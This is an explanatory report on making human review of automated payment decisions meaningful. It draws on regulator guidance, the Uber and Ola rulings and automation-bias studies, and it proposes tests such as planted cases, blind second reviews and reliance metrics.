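In its July 2025 guidance, the Dutch data protection authority asks reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) gives the reason, which is that people who see only what the system used tend to rely on its output. When a bank account has changed, the telephone call to the shop gives the reviewer information that the system did not use.

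A firm can turn this guidance into five questions and test each one.

| Question | How to test it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reviewer understand the case? | Ask why the alert arose and which fact would settle it | The reviewer can only repeat the score |
| Does the reviewer see evidence beyond the score? | Check which documents the reviewer opened | Approvals made from the AI's summary alone |
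| Is there enough time? | Compare the time spent with what a careful colleague needs | Twenty seconds for a six-minute task |
| Can the reviewer change the outcome? | Have the reviewer reject a test case, and see what the system does | Rejecting a recommendation needs a manager's consent, but accepting it doesn't |
| Does the reviewer sometimes change it? | Count the changed outcomes and read several | Nobody can produce an example |

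The test results may differ between recommendations in the same queue. When the ICO examined automated recruitment tools, it often saw evidence that hiring managers studied the high-scoring candidates and were unlikely to look at the low-scoring ones. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager reads the files marked green and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked to confirm them. A reviewer at a payment firm could likewise study the companies that the software recommends accepting and approve the refusals with little scrutiny. The firm should therefore run the five tests separately for each kind of recommendation.

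### What Uber could not prove

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of four drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud. The drivers wanted an explanation under the GDPR, and the court held that they had a right to one only if the decisions were solely automated. Uber said its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand.

The court wasn't convinced that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the employees had. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no example of the team talking to a driver after a temporary block and before deciding whether to make it permanent. Uber insisted that people had made the decisions, and a lower court had agreed.

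The drivers didn't win everything, as the court rejected one driver's request (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*). Uber's employees may have worked carefully, but the company would still have lost because it couldn't prove that they had. A payment firm should be able to produce its reviewers' training records and several files in which a person overruled the software.

The court also ruled against Ola, another ride company, on the same day. Ola calculated "fraud probability scores" for its drivers, and *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists these scores among the processes the court treated as automated decisions. Metikoš explains that the companies had to disclose the factors in a decision and their relative weight, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. A payment firm that scores sole traders for fraud could receive a request for the same information.

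A later case involved no reviewers. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over account deactivations between 2018 and 2022, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) and Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands Data Protection Authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*. Uber denies automating permanent deactivations. But the authority also objected to temporary ones for suspected fraud, which makes the case relevant to payments. A sole trader whose account is frozen automatically may lose income just as a driver does, and the ICO's draft gives freezing a bank account as an example of a decision that may be significant.

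Automatic holds are defensible in many cases. A sanctions hold is the easiest to justify because the law forbids the firm to release the money. If a hold rests only on the firm's own fraud score, a person should review it within hours, and the trader needs a way to object.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's recommendation without checking it enough. The experiments described here come from other fields, so they are better evidence of what causes the bias than of how common it is among payment reviewers.

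*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how tutors and people recruited on Prolific made decisions about tutoring. When the AI attached a wrong label, the tutors decided wrongly 66% of the time and the Prolific participants 75.5%. Participants who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer errors on these questions, though the tutors would probably have made some of their errors without the AI. When the AI gave only written reasoning, the tutors no longer did significantly better than the Prolific participants. That might be chance, but it is a reason to be careful with AI that attaches a persuasive memo to every file.

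If payment reviewers performed equally poorly, they would catch 34% of the software's errors, not the 80% assumed in the break-even example. The amount at which a $4 review pays for itself would rise from $2,500 to about $5,900.

Payment staff may do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that resembled their own. Payment reviewers are also experts doing familiar work, but a reviewer with 400 alerts to finish by evening has a strong reason to hurry too.

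*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Many compliance screens create the first problem, because closing an alert takes one click and escalating it means filling in a form. The firm should make the two choices equally easy, for example by requiring a one-sentence reason for either.

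It's less clear how much training helps. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy items, the West Point group's odds of following it were about 61% lower than the public's, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and experience with AI. Military training may explain the difference, but so may the way the academy selects its students, and the comparison can't separate the two.

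### Recommendation first or judgement first

Most review screens show the software's recommendation first. At Stripe, for example, the reviewer reads the AI's answer as background before giving their own. A screen could instead hide the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a first judgement, such as "same person", "different person" or "can't tell".

Showing the AI's recommendation first is faster and points the reviewer to the relevant evidence. But if the reviewer then agrees, nobody can tell whether they would have reached the same conclusion alone. Asking reviewers to judge first records their independent view, though they can still follow bad advice afterwards, as an experiment with medical experts shows.

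In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), the experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer on whether the proportion was above 25%. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one. The study puts automation bias at about 7% (38 out of 560), but this understates the danger of a wrong recommendation, because the 560 include many cases in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert.

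People hold on to a first judgement more firmly when they are confident in it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 answers on which 27 people had initially disagreed with an AI. They adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they rated their confidence 1 out of 5, and 35.9% of the time when they rated it 5. The group was small and the researchers ran this analysis after the experiment, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. A reviewer who has only guessed will probably give way to the AI, so reviewers should see the documents on screen and base their first judgement on them.

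Asking reviewers about the case may work better than asking how confident they are. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested several additions to a decision screen. Asking people to reflect on their own confidence made little difference. Questions from the AI that made them examine its suggestion helped them tell good advice from bad, though they still tended to follow wrong advice. For adverse media, such a question might be "What connects this article to the applicant?"

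None of this shows which order is better for payment reviews, so a firm should test both on its own staff. It could prepare 300 cases with wrong recommendations and randomly split them into two groups of 150. Reviewers would see the recommendation first in one group and judge the case first in the other. If they miss the error in 30 cases when they see the recommendation first but only 15 when they judge first, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The firm should also include correct recommendations, since reviewers who judge first might reject more of those.

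Judging first takes longer, and a firm needn't require it everywhere. It makes most sense for customer refusals and for sanctions matches that depend on a name, where a wrong answer does serious harm. For other work, the firm could use it on a random 5% of cases and still have something to measure.

### Why a low disagreement rate proves nothing

The disagreement rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers overturn. Managers like it because the system can calculate it at no cost. But suppose the software makes 10,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong.

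| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations overturned | Right recommendations overturned | Disagreement rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the evidence | 90 | 10 | 1% | 20 |
| Overturns files at random | 1 | 99 | 1% | 198 |
| Always agrees | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100 |

The first two reviewers disagree with the software at the same rate, though one removes most of the errors and the other nearly doubles them. A low rate is just as hard to interpret. If the software improves and makes only 10 errors, even a perfect reviewer disagrees on just 0.1% of files, which is hard to distinguish from never disagreeing. Setting a target rate of, say, 2% would only teach staff to overturn some good recommendations.

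The important measure is which recommendations the reviewer overturns. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) explains that researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. The reviewer who reads the evidence accepts 10 of the 100 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 10%, while the one who decides at random accepts 99.

If reviewers judge each case before seeing the AI's answer, the firm can calculate two more measures from *More Isn't Always Better* (2026): how often reviewers switch to the AI's answer when it is right and they were wrong, and how often they keep their own correct answer when the AI is wrong. The experts who assessed tissue samples would have needed to do the second more often.

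To calculate any of these rates, the firm needs to know the correct answer for each case. The daily queue doesn't supply it, so the firm has to get it from a second reviewer or use cases it has prepared.

### Sixty-three seconds

Time per case is easier to measure. If one person reviews 400 alerts in a seven-hour day, the average is

7 × 3,600 / 400 = 63 seconds

This leaves no time for breaks. At the six minutes per alert assumed earlier for sanctions reviews, the same person could finish only 70. If a firm's procedure describes a six-minute review but its staff each close 400 alerts a day, the firm is not following its procedure.

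The average can still mislead. If 300 of the alerts are obvious and take 20 seconds each, the other 100 get 192 seconds each, which may be enough for many of them. So the firm should look at the time spent on difficult cases and compare it with the documents the reviewer opened. Forcing reviewers to keep a file open for two minutes would achieve little, because they can look at something else in the meantime.

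Time pressure can also make mistakes worse without making them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, wrong advice misled the experts about as often with time pressure as without it, but their estimates were further from the truth when they had to hurry. A payment firm that only counts errors would miss this, so it should also record how much money each wrong approval released.

### Second reviews and planted cases

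The blind second review suggested earlier for refused applicants also works for other finished cases, as long as the second reviewer doesn't see the first decision. If the two reviewers disagree, a third person decides, since the second reviewer may be the one who is wrong. If this process found 8 mistakes in 100 customer refusals, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate would be about 3.5% to 15%, which is imprecise but enough to show that the firm has a problem.

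A random sample works for fairly common errors, such as unfair refusals. Missed sanctions matches are too rare for that, so the firm has to plant known matches in the queue and count how many the reviewers miss.

If reviewers catch all 300 planted matches, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 1% on their miss rate, with 95% confidence. A team that missed 1% of matches would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of catching all 300. If reviewers miss one, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

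The result applies to the team as a whole. If ten people each handled 30 planted matches and caught them all, any one person's miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. The result also applies only to the kinds of match the firm planted. Catching 300 exact copies of list entries would be little evidence that the team can catch Turkish spellings of Arabic names.

Planted matches have to come with a wrong recommendation, such as "different person, close the alert". Otherwise a reviewer who always agrees with the software would pass. The firm should include the situations that have defeated reviewers before:

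- an alert on a listed person that four colleagues have already dismissed;
- a passport that matches the list entry, in a file whose summary does not mention it;
- a telephone call asking customer service to lift a test suspension.

Some planted cases should contain the opposite error, such as a recommendation to refuse an honest company. Otherwise, a reviewer could score well by refusing every case.

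Reviewers must not be able to recognise planted cases, but the execution service must, so that a missed case can't send real money and a caught one can't lead to a false report to OFAC. Staff should know that the firm plants cases, though not when. This will make them somewhat more careful, so the measured miss rate may be lower than the rate in an untested queue. Planting only one or two cases a day for each reviewer reduces the effect. With ten reviewers and two cases each per day, the firm would reach 300 planted cases in 15 working days.

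When a reviewer misses a case, the firm should first check whether other reviewers missed it too. If eight out of ten did, the cause is probably the screen or the training. Disciplining the eight would leave the cause in place and teach other reviewers to hide their mistakes.

### The case against human review

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot perform the oversight they require. He argues that the policies do harm because they make faulty algorithms look acceptable. An organisation can buy a poor system, assign an employee to oversee it and blame the employee when something goes wrong. Green wants organisations to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

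Green wrote about governments, but payment firms face the same temptation. Reviewing the 10,000 files in the example above costs $40,000 at $4 each. The reviewer who always agrees prevents no errors, and the one who overturns files at random adds 98 errors. A manager who believes that a person checks everything may also put off fixing the model.

Warning reviewers about automation bias could also make them distrust the AI too much. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the EU's AI Act may encourage suppliers to design systems that lead people to overcorrect. Keeping decisions with people under the law could mean tolerating some human errors. In payments, some of those errors would leave customers with frozen payouts and unfair refusals.

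According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*, organisations that responded to the Dutch authority's consultation raised another objection: meaningful intervention is impossible when an algorithm relies on incomprehensible data and processes. This is too pessimistic for most payment decisions. An approver can check a name against a passport without understanding how a model compares names. But the objection is right if a customer's risk score rests on patterns that nobody can check against a document, and the firm shouldn't use such a score to refuse anyone.

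Somebody has to be accountable, as defenders of human review often reply, but that person doesn't have to approve every file personally. In the PayPal case, OFAC penalised the company and counted managers' and supervisors' knowledge of the conduct as an aggravating factor. Whoever decides that each reviewer will handle 400 alerts a day has more control over the miss rate than any reviewer does, and should be accountable for it.

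A stronger reply is that people can deal with cases nobody foresaw. Software designed around steady sales can't account for the hotel contract the espresso company has just won, but an analyst can phone and ask for the contract. At American Express, an analyst following up a media alert found the connection after the ordinary sanctions review had failed. This supports giving people fewer and more unusual cases, with enough time for each, but gives little support to having them confirm thousands of routine ones.

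Customers also need a person who can hear their side. If the software has confused a company with another of the same name, the company can supply facts that were never in the file. A review after a complaint is therefore more likely to change the outcome than a second look at the same evidence, though it helps only customers who complain.

Firms should adopt the part of Green's argument that calls for evidence that human review works, and they can gather that evidence with planted cases. Suppose reviewers miss 60 of 300 wrong recommendations even after the firm has improved their training and screens. If the review is the firm's own precaution, the firm can replace it with something that works better, such as a program that compares every payout with the stored account. For significant decisions about individuals in the UK, the firm can usually admit that the process is automated and provide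 the safeguards that the law then requires. For customer acceptance in the EU, Article 76(5) will allow neither option from July 2027, so the firm would have to give its reviewers fewer files or better evidence, and then test them again.
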